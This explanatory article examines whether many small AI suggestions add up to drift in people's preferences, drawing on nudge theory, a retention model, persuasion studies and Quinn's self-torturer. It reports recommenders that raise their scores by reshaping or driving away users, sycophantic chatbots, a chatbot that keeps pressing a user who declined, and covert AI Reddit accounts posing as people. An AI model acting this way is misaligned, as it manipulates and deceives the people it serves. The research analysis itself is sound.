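# Cumulative preference drift from repeated small influences by AI systems

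## What preference drift is and how a single influence is judged

Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants or likes, spread over many interactions. People's tastes and opinions drift for many reasons, including age, friends, a new job and the news. A more recent possible cause is software that makes suggestions, such as music and video recommenders, tools that finish a person's sentences, and chatbots that people talk to for advice or company. Any one suggestion usually has a tiny effect, if any, and the person can turn it down. Researchers disagree about whether thousands of suggestions add up to a larger change, and about whether that change would matter.

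In an invented example, a woman starts using three AI systems in January: a smart speaker that plays recommended music, an email assistant that completes her sentences, and a chatbot she talks to every evening. She can skip any song, type over any completion and ignore any reply. If she hears thirty recommended tracks, sees ten completions and reads twenty chatbot replies a day, she receives about 22,000 suggestions in a year. By December she prefers ambient electronic music to the folk she used to play, her emails are more effusive, and she has decided that her brother takes advantage of her. She cannot identify a single song, completion or reply that caused these changes. She may also have changed in the same ways without these systems.

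### What it is that drifts

A preference ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". On the most common reading, preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a person can choose something other than what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to drop the mental part and define preferences by choices alone. If he was right, the woman's choice to play ambient music now is enough to establish that she prefers it. If preferences are states of mind, she might still prefer folk and be playing what the speaker offers, and it takes some work to tell. Most of the worry about drift assumes that preferences are states of mind.

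Beliefs and attitudes differ from preferences. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and at least some beliefs can be checked against the world. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) adopts the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken's standard definition of an attitude as a tendency that people express by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". If a woman thinks her brother never repaid a loan, that is a belief. Her coolness towards him is an attitude, and her wish to spend Christmas with friends rather than with him is a preference. The three often change together, but they don't have to. She can come to like ambient music more, for example, and still rank folk higher.

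Attitudes also need not be stable. Albarracin and colleagues count as attitudes both the evaluations people retrieve from memory and those they form on the spot from whatever is in front of them. A person who answers a questionnaire just after reading a persuasive text may be reporting the second kind, which could be gone by the next day.

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, use "drift" for a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. This definition assumes that an outside influence caused the change. It is safer to call any gradual change over many interactions drift, whatever produced it, and then ask how much of it a given system caused. Answering that requires a baseline, meaning an estimate of how the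 person's preferences would have developed without the influence. The person's earlier preferences are a poor baseline because people change anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat the baseline as a counterfactual path and point out that the right one depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be how the same pupil's preferences would have developed with a human tutor.

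Most studies measure shifts in attitudes or in behaviour, such as clicks and plays, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Researchers have to infer it from what people choose or say. Choices depend on the available options, which the system under study often controls, and answers depend on how the question is asked. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options, and others in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Asking people about a preference is also a small influence on it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which proposes a way to predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences, acknowledges that there is "no ground truth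 for human preferences" and instead checks whether its model predicts what users do. Attitude scales are at least easy to use, and researchers can give them before and after an influence.

### How the systems produce their suggestions

A recommender picks items from a catalogue and presents them to the user. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example from the streaming service Yandex Music. On the service's smart speakers, music starts without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. The model takes in the listener's history in order, including likes and the share of each track played, then proposes a batch of candidate tracks, scores them and sorts them. Each new play or skip enters that history, and the company also keeps retraining the model on recent listening, releasing an updated version every ten minutes. This feedback is limited evidence of what people like, because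 they mostly listen while doing something else and may let a song finish because they love it or because they are too busy to skip it. What the designers reward also matters, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites theoretical work in which a recommender gains an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

A writing assistant works from a language model, a program that predicts likely next words from the text so far. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that made the idea familiar, which offers to complete a sentence while the user is still typing it. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, everyone can now have the assistant draft whole emails, or pick a one-click reply in their own tone and refine it before sending. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes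 an update that lets the assistant also use material from the user's own mail and files. A Google executive told Fortune (2026) that the assistant adapts to users by reading their past emails, including the greetings and sign-offs. By Google's count, 70% of business users of the drafting tool took its suggestion, but this figure doesn't show how often they did so or how much they rewrote.

A companion chatbot, which people use for company or personal advice, also runs on a language model, but here the user reads the words instead of sending them. It composes each reply from the conversation so far and, if the user has memory switched on, from notes on earlier conversations. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) distinguish both of these from a change to the model itself, which isn't needed for the replies to become more personal. They also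 compare chatbots with feeds. A feed mostly selects and orders what other people have made, whereas a chatbot can answer an objection the user raised a minute ago and ask a question that draws out more about her. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. When the woman complains about her brother, the chatbot will probably take her side, and the next evening's conversation may start from that position.

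### Judging one suggestion at a time

All of these suggestions are reversible influences, meaning the person can easily refuse or undo each one. A natural way to judge them is a per-interaction test, which checks whether each influence, taken on its own, was easy to turn down.

The idea comes from the literature on nudges. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended small changes to how options are laid out that steer people without forbidding anything, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. They wrote that an intervention must be "easy and cheap to avoid" to count as a mere nudge. Saghai (2013) observes in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* that they also admitted having no clear definition of "easily avoided".

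For Saghai, a nudge has to leave the person's options as they were, or add to them, and it has to be easy to resist, which means that she could oppose the pressure without effort if she did not want to go along. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from following it, and the influence must not come in a form, or at a moment, that seriously weakens those two abilities, as time pressure, stress, fatigue and distraction do. For policies that reach many people, the standard is what an average member of the group could manage. The cafeteria meets these conditions, but a television advertisement in which a monotone voice reads out a drug's side effects over pictures of butterflies does not, because it draws attention away from what the viewer needs to hear, although a determined viewer could still resist it. In a later reply to critics, Saghai restated the condition more simply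 as the ability to resist the attempt easily.

One exception matters for recommenders and chatbots. The definition depends on what the person could do if she did not want to go along, so it presupposes that she already wants something. Where she has no relevant preference, goal or belief, the influence shapes one from scratch, and Saghai holds that the criterion of easy resistance does not apply. He thinks it is debatable how often this happens in health policy. It may well be more common with music, because a listener who has never heard a genre has no view with which to resist a recommendation.

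Nudges in this account are also intentional acts, and nobody at a streaming service decided to play this woman that song. The test still applies to software, because whether she can easily skip the song does not depend on what anyone intended. Most of the suggestions in her year would pass, though some are less clear than they look. She hears the music while doing something else and talks to the chatbot at the end of the day, and distraction and fatigue are both on the list of things that weaken resistance. Saghai also cites psychologists who find that people seldom re-examine something that feels right, and a completion in her own style might well feel right to her.

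The test separates a suggestion from a threat or a trick without treating every influence as an offence. Saghai notes that a rule requiring express consent would forbid the most ordinary dealings between people. The test is also easy to apply, because a reviewer can judge one reply and one "skip" button before a product is released, without predicting how anyone's life will go. Li and colleagues, who want safety assessments to cover much longer stretches of use, accept that checks on single outputs often have a clear target and a repeatable way of scoring. But the test covers particular choices and does not account for how many of them there are.

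### How to read the evidence

Evidence on drift comes mainly from experiments and from records of ordinary use. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to receive an influence or not. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is due to the influence or to luck. Companies routinely run such experiments, which they call A/B tests. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day test in which some listeners kept the existing podcast recommender and others got a version with an extra source of suggestions. The second group streamed 14.3% more from shows that were new to them. This is good evidence that recommendations change what people play, but it shows little about whether they came to want different things. Because both groups had a recommender, the test also cannot show what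 would have happened without one.

Psychologists usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. The effect is the gap between the two group averages divided by that spread:

effect in SD = (average with the influence − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5. If a group that read a persuasive message averages 4.3 and a group that didn't averages 4.0, the effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above 58% of it, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves them above 69%. An average effect of 0.2 SD might mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 2 SD and the rest didn't move.

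Yandex's new recommender raised likes by 11.42% in the company's own A/B test, according to the *Sona Technical Report*, but nobody can convert that percentage to standard deviations without knowing how much likes vary among listeners.

Small effects also require large samples to detect. For the standard 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, a researcher needs roughly 400 people in each group. For an effect a tenth as large, the number rises a hundredfold, to about 40,000. If one song or one chatbot reply moves a person by 0.02 SD or less, an ordinary experiment on a single suggestion will probably miss the effect. The experimenter has to increase the dose (the strength of each influence) or the exposure (how many times or for how long people encounter it).

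Observational logs record a large amount of exposure to recommendations. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) uses ten years of music and podcast streams from about 10,000 people, including the reason each playback ended, such as a skip or pause. Their listening changes enough that a model gets worse at predicting it unless engineers keep retraining the model. Possible causes include the season, new releases, a change in daily routine and a newly acquired taste. Because the recommendations were not randomly assigned, the log alone cannot show how much of the change the recommendations caused. The same problem arises with chatbots. Li and colleagues note that if someone grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because of the isolation, or both.

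### Three views

One view is that small reversible influences accumulate, so a person's wants and opinions can change greatly over a year of suggestions even if each suggestion passes the per-interaction test. Another is that these influences mostly fade before the next one arrives or cancel each other out, so the test misses little. A third is that people may change a great deal, but that this is not a harm in itself, since wants have always formed under outside influence and some changes are for the better.

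## The view that small reversible influences add up

People who hold this view can accept that almost every suggestion in the woman's year was harmless and still worry about their combined effect. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the mistake safety reviewers make when they sample a system's outputs, find nothing unacceptable, and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But the assistant endorses the same account over many sessions, and the person may find other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate and don't claim that every system behaves this way.

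The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that small departures from accuracy or honesty in each interaction compound across everyone who uses the system. Some experimental support comes from Glickman and Sharot (2025), as described in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026). They found that small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people kept interacting with an AI system, and that participants did not recognise the system's part in this. Errors of judgement are closer to beliefs than to preferences, so the finding is better evidence that small influences add up than that they change what people want.

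### A model of how shifts accumulate

Whether small shifts add up depends largely on how much of each one is left when the next arrives. Suppose every influence moves a person by δ (delta), measured in standard deviations, and a share ρ (rho) of whatever shift she has built up survives until the next influence. This share is the retention rate. After the first influence her shift is δ. By the time of the second, ρδ remains and the new influence adds another δ. Continuing in this way gives:

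total after n influences = δ + δρ + δρ² + … + δρⁿ⁻¹ = δ(1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is below 1, the total never passes δ / (1 − ρ). At that level, she loses as much between two influences as the next one adds. If ρ is 1, nothing fades, and the total after n influences is n times δ.

Take one influence a week with δ = 0.02 SD, too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. After a year the results are:

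| Weekly retention (ρ) | Time for half of a shift to fade | Total after 52 weeks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| 0.95 | about 13 weeks | 0.37 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 0.99 | about 69 weeks | 0.81 SD | 2.00 SD |
| 1 | never | 1.04 SD | none |

The weekly influence is the same in every row. With ρ = 0.5, a year of it leaves the woman about where she started, while with ρ = 1 it moves her from the middle of the population to above 85% of it. Small differences in retention matter a lot near the top of the range, since going from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the year's total. A study that measures only the immediate effect of a message therefore can't settle the dispute, however precise it is.

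Even a large shift can fade once the influences stop. If ρ is 0.95 and they stop after a year, the shift of 0.37 SD halves in about three months and falls to roughly 0.03 SD after another year. It is therefore important to know what happens after people switch a feed off. If someone keeps using the system, the shift stays near its ceiling.

The calculation so far assumes that every influence pushes the same way. If each one is equally likely to push in either direction, most of them cancel, and the typical total with full retention is δ√n = 0.02 × √52, or about 0.14 SD. With ρ = 0.95 it is about 0.06 SD. Under full retention, the gap widens with time because a consistent push grows in proportion to n and a random one only in proportion to √n. Even a modest bias then eventually produces large drift. If 60% of the influences push one way and 40% the other, the average shift is about 0.2 SD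 after one year and 2 SD after ten.

The model holds δ and ρ fixed, but both probably vary in practice. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), recommendation cues shifted how people rated songs, particularly when they trusted the system. Participants were sensitive to the system's accuracy within the first ten trials. If trust raises δ, a recommender that is usually right will have more influence when it is biased.

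A personalised assistant might also slow drift down. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates an assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values and, at each step, influences her towards that average. Because the average lags behind her current values, the assistant pulls her back towards earlier ones. The researchers worry that people will get stuck with old values when their circumstances change, which is nearly the opposite of drift.

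### Why the pushes might share a direction

If consistent bias makes drift large, holders of this view need a reason to expect such bias. The best-known reason concerns incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing users or driving some away, so that those who remain are easier to predict. The paper calls changing or driving away users a form of cheating. Nobody has to intend it, because the designers specified a score but not which ways of raising it were acceptable.

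An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. Changing a user reduces reward now and increases it later, so a system that learns only from immediate results should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues show that this protection can fail. In one abstract test, a learner repeatedly chose between an option that gave more reward now and one that gave more at the next step, and the researchers rewarded it only for the present step. Under ordinary training it chose the immediate reward, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now gave up present reward for future reward, although the researchers had not changed how they rewarded them.

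The same researchers built a toy news recommender in which a user's interest in a topic rises whenever an article on it takes the top position. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the simulated users' interests moved faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker systems may not be able to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built drift into the environment, but their result shows that changing the training method can increase it even when the system is scored the same way.

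Carroll, Dragan and colleagues extended the argument from prediction to long-run engagement in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. In some regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. Users also partly adopt whatever tastes will be convenient given what they expect to see. The simulations included one recommender designed to satisfy users at each step and another trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to maximise engagement over the whole sequence.

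The long-run recommender scored 7.49 when the researchers valued the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time, against 5.71 for the step-by-step one. When they valued the same items by the users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the step-by-step one 1.99. The long-run recommender's users ended up engaged with things they would originally have found worthless. The step-by-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less, so short-sighted training reduces this kind of drift without removing it. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on the incentive, and that they can't guarantee the same results with real people.

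These papers established that the incentive is possible, but there is much less evidence from live systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender trained with reinforcement learning. One correction to its training nearly tripled how often it proposed videos outside the historical top ranks, and a further correction raised watch time by 0.85%. The survey notes that the trial did not isolate any benefit from shaping what users would want later, so better matching to existing tastes could explain the whole gain. Watch time rises either way, so it is hard to tell the two apart from a company's usual figures. The incentive is a good reason to look for drift in deployed recommenders, but it is not evidence that drift has happened.

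Sycophantic chatbots could push users consistently without any long-run planning, because their agreement moves each user further in the direction she already leans. That direction stays the same for each user across conversations but differs between users. A study that reports only the average opinion might find no change, because users who move left offset users who move right.

### What a per-interaction test can miss

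Even if some influences do accumulate, each of them could still pass a per-interaction test.

One difficulty with testing how easily people can refuse an influence is that they may not refuse it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a user who can resist a platform by clicking less. If she keeps clicking at the same rate, her opinion ends up as far from its starting point as the model allows. If she clicks less and less, it returns. If she cuts down only as much as she needs to, it stays within a limit she has set. The test would give the platform the same result in all three cases, because she was equally able to click less in each.

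Real users refuse many of the videos they are offered. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform where a typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. She rejects the other 280 or so, usually with one swipe. But each swipe brings up another video from the same feed, so rejecting single videos doesn't take her out of it, and she spends about 1.8 hours a day in the app.

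*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) gives an invented example of a tired worker who tells a chatbot several times that she doesn't want to finish a report that night. The chatbot keeps proposing easier ways to finish, and eventually points out that she could close the window but is still there, arguing. She writes the report, feels rather proud, and trusts the chatbot more afterwards. She could have left at any point, but by the end she was glad she had stayed. It is hard to say which of the chatbot's replies a reviewer should have rejected.

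Her satisfaction raises a further difficulty because earlier influences have already changed the person who judges each new one. Saghai's condition of easy resistance concerns someone who does not want to go along. The woman with the smart speaker would have wanted to skip an ambient track in March, but by October she no longer does. The influence therefore becomes more acceptable to its target as it succeeds. The gap between 7.49 and −0.08 in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues has the same source. Yao also argues that a chatbot may feel more useful and better attuned to the user while its replies depend less and less on what the user has just asked for.

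Careful reasoning might not protect her either. Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which an idealised chatbot user, with no emotions or social needs, updates correctly on each new piece of information and can still come to believe something false. The result comes from a formal model and concerns beliefs rather than preferences, but it suggests that a person can handle every message sensibly and still be misled if the selection of messages is skewed.

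Early steps also change which options appear later. Evidence for this comes from a large field experiment. In spring 2022, the short-video platform enlisted 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had been shown one. Luo and colleagues then followed 200,000 people, half of them from this group. About 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

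Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminder produced new data, and the recommender then showed them more videos of that kind. A reviewer who judged the clip alone would surely have passed it, since it ran for less than thirty seconds, anyone could swipe it away, and it advised people to sleep, but the effect that mattered was on the rest of the feed. The experiment supports only part of the accumulation view, because on Luo and colleagues' reading the platform detected a taste that people already had rather than giving them a new one.

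The same kind of feedback may occur in conversation. Li and colleagues note that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests for something don't prove that the user wanted it independently. They draw on social media research in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. They add that such a loop doesn't always escalate and that other experiences can weaken it.

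Finally, a person uses several systems, and nobody adds up their effects. The woman's email assistant offers her warm, enthusiastic phrases, and her chatbot may address her in the same tone every evening. Each company can test its own product and find a shift too small to worry about. If three systems each move the same preference by δ a week in the same direction, the weekly push is 3δ, and the year's total at ρ = 0.95 rises from 0.37 SD to about 1.1 SD. If their directions are unrelated, the typical combined push is only about 1.7δ, and its direction won't stay the same. The size of the combined effect therefore depends on how alike the systems are. There is some reason to expect them to be alike, because developers commonly train chatbots on what users approve of. There is also reason to include writing tools in the total, because people's stated views have moved towards the assistant's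 in co-writing experiments. An influence budget, meaning a limit on the total shift over a period, would have to cover all of these systems to limit their combined effect.

### Quinn's self-torturer

Well before recommender feeds existed, Quinn (1990) described acceptable steps leading to an unacceptable end in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. He imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the man may try out all the settings, and then he must either leave the dial where it was or move it up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000 and is permanent. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At the top he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. Quinn thought that most of us resemble this man in some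 way, for instance when one more bite of food makes no visible difference to our weight but many bites do.

Nearly everyone agrees that the man should take some money and stop, but they disagree about what he does wrong if he doesn't. Quinn's solution was that the man should make a reasonable plan at the start and stick to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain the mistake of a man who never made a plan and kept taking the money. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the man has a vague goal, a life reasonably free of pain, and no single step defeats it. In their view, his choices are irrational as a whole, though no single choice is. White thinks this leaves it unclear why the man should stop at any particular moment, and proposes judging each step against the plan it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted it.

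Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, replies on behalf of standard choice theory. Each extra $10,000 is worth a little less to the man than the one before, while the current keeps rising. At some setting the next payment must be worth less than the pain that comes with it, even though he can't feel the difference. On this account there is a first bad step, which he fails to notice. Budolfson adds that the man probably couldn't identify the best stopping point until he was well past it.

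A per-interaction test fails in practice under both diagnoses, but for different reasons. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a reviewer with perfect instruments could examine all thousand steps and find no fault in any of them. If the choice theorists are right, a fault exists, but the reviewer would have to detect a loss too small for the man himself to feel.

The case is a weaker guide to whether drift occurs. Quinn's dial stays where the man leaves it, which assumes ρ = 1. If the dial slipped halfway back to zero between moves, he would never get past setting 2, and there would be no puzzle. The case shows what follows from full retention but gives no reason to expect it. The man also has better information than the woman with the smart speaker, because he can try setting 1,000 in the first week, while she cannot find out in advance what she will be like in December.

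The most serious difference is that a person whose preferences have drifted may look back and approve of the result. Quinn's man cares about money and comfort from beginning to end, and by that standard he can see that he has done badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) restricts its discussion to people like him, who keep certain large concerns throughout. It notes that if someone changes so much that no such concerns persist, inconsistent choices over time may be inevitable.

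How well the analogy fits the woman depends on how deeply her preferences have changed. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with passing wants at the surface, then practical goals, then commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values underneath. She may have stopped wanting to phone her brother while still thinking of herself as someone who stays close to her family. In that case she is much like Quinn's man, because she can regret how the year has changed her by a standard she still holds. But if the year has also changed what she values in a family, she will have no complaint, and anyone who thinks she was harmed will need a standard other than her present preferences.

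## The view that small influences fade or cancel out

Sceptics can accept the calculation of how retained shifts add up and still expect little drift, because they dispute its inputs. They think that most of each shift soon fades, that ordinary use exposes people to much weaker influence than experiments do, and that friends, news and rival AI systems push in other directions.

### How much of a large effect survives

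*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the finding that sceptics most need to explain. The study compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated the policy again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a bot about something unrelated to politics.

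AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The advantage seems to come from the volume of information, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's message length and typing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

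Most of the effect then faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, the AI had also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

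Small influences can still accumulate even if only 14% of a shift remains after ten months. If the shift fades at a steady rate, about 96% of it is retained each week, so one influence a week could build up to more than twenty times the effect of a single one. A 14-minute argument cannot accumulate that much, because twenty times 12.9 points would exceed the scale, so later conversations must achieve less than the first. *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, an announcement from the London School of Economics, also quotes researchers who expect psychological limits on how far anyone can be moved. An influence of 0.02 SD has much more room to build up.

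An earlier American experiment found faster fading. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points and was still up about 5 points five weeks later. That implies a weekly retention rate of 0.83 and a ceiling of roughly six times a single influence. On a broader index of three questions, people kept more of the shift, which raises the ceiling to about nine times a single influence.

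Both calculations assume that the effect of a passing remark fades no faster than that of a long argument full of facts, which is doubtful. Even so, fading at these rates would slow accumulation but not prevent it. The sceptics' argument about the dose is stronger.

### Receiving a message before accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which takes exposure and some attention, and only then can she accept or reject it. For a whole population, this gives:

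average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

If a message moves its readers by 10 points but reaches only one person in a hundred, it moves the population average by 0.1 points. Survey experiments measure the effect on readers but set reach close to 100%, because they pay people to take part and tell them to read carefully. Researchers call this forced exposure.

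Chen and colleagues tried to estimate both factors. In their experiment, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. They then ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If each of those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

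A message may also have less effect on the people who do receive it, because they pay less attention at home than in a study. The researchers asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about videos, so they are at best a rough guide to how much a chatbot's effect would shrink.

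Newer models have raised the second factor without changing the first. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots increased support for the same immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The researchers had again assigned survey-takers to the conversations.

The two-step account fits a campaign trying to reach strangers much better than it fits the woman with the smart speaker. She opens the chatbot herself every evening, so nobody has to recruit her. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some of those conversations are about politics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study was limited to a single conversation, and they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come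 to trust them.

A sceptic can answer that people can use a system without receiving a message about a particular thing. Perhaps two of the woman's twenty replies in an evening mention her brother, and neither contains close to 37 claims. She only half-listens to the music. Her yearly total of 22,000 suggestions therefore greatly overstates how many influence any one preference. This seems right, so an estimate of drift needs to count relevant influences rather than total time in an app.

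### From the laboratory to ordinary life

If AI persuades better than professionals, its effects should be visible outside experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by around 10 points out of 100, but tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. If that holds more widely, an assistant's knowledge of its user may add less to its influence than people fear.

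In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One of the campaigns that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand people targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by around four points. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much interest from real audiences.

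The reply rate is the most useful of these figures because it measures the receive step directly. The election result is much less informative, since polls miss for many reasons and a four-point miss could easily hide half a point of persuasion in the other direction. An AI-generated advertisement also differs from a conversation with an AI. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out recommenders and considers only direct attempts to communicate information and opinions.

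The absence of evidence is even weaker support for this view when drift is slow. Most experiments can't detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and no event like an election measures changes in someone's musical taste or feelings about a relative. Sceptics who infer that drift is small because nobody has seen it need to name a study that would have detected it.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also trusts general impressions from the world more than the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. He objects that the charity test involved only fractions of a pound. But he also reports a case that counts against the sceptics. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the accounts changed people's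 minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of users. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. This happened outside the laboratory, but in a forum where people post their opinions to have them challenged, so the audience was already willing to listen.

### What the person would otherwise have heard

Another argument is that a system does influence people, but its effect is only the difference from a baseline that includes whatever would have influenced them in its place. Tappin, a psychologist at LSE and one of the researchers on the June 2026 comparison, says in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that anyone judging a chatbot should always ask "Compared to what?"

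The June experiments show that AI's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the test involving canvassers, AI's effect was about 12.8 points relative to a neutral chat. But if a campaign replaces its canvassers with AI, voters would have heard a persuasive case anyway, so the AI adds only 5.9 points. Similarly, a listener whose smart speaker introduces her to ambient music might otherwise have picked up the taste from a radio station or a flatmate.

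The argument doesn't always make the effect smaller. Suppose the woman complains to her chatbot about her brother, and it takes her side. If she would otherwise have phoned a friend who always agrees with her, the chatbot has changed very little. If she would have phoned her mother, who would have defended him, the chatbot's effect includes both its own influence and the loss of her mother's opposing influence. An experiment with a neutral control group would then understate the effect. The comparison also has to cover the whole year, because after six months of evenings spent talking to a chatbot about her family, she may no longer be in the habit of phoning her mother.

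Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so whether AI leaves citizens better informed depends on how it compares with what it displaces. This comparison can clear a system or strengthen the case against it, but it requires evidence about the alternative, so a company can't clear its product merely by observing that other influences exist.

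### When influences offset one another

The remaining argument, that opposing influences cancel, has experimental support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Both versions substantially changed participants' beliefs. Corrections given after the misleading conversations reversed their effect.

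Those corrections reached the participants because the researchers delivered them. Outside an experiment, the two-step account also applies to the opposing message. A sceptic who says that political messages seldom reach anyone can't also assume that the messages needed to offset a chatbot's influence will arrive in time. They might, since people hear from friends and the news without seeking out an argument, but that claim needs its own evidence.

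Rival systems raise a further problem. Suppose each system's push on a preference has a part *c* that all systems share and a part *e* that is its own. For someone who divides her time equally among *k* systems, the average push is:

average push = c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

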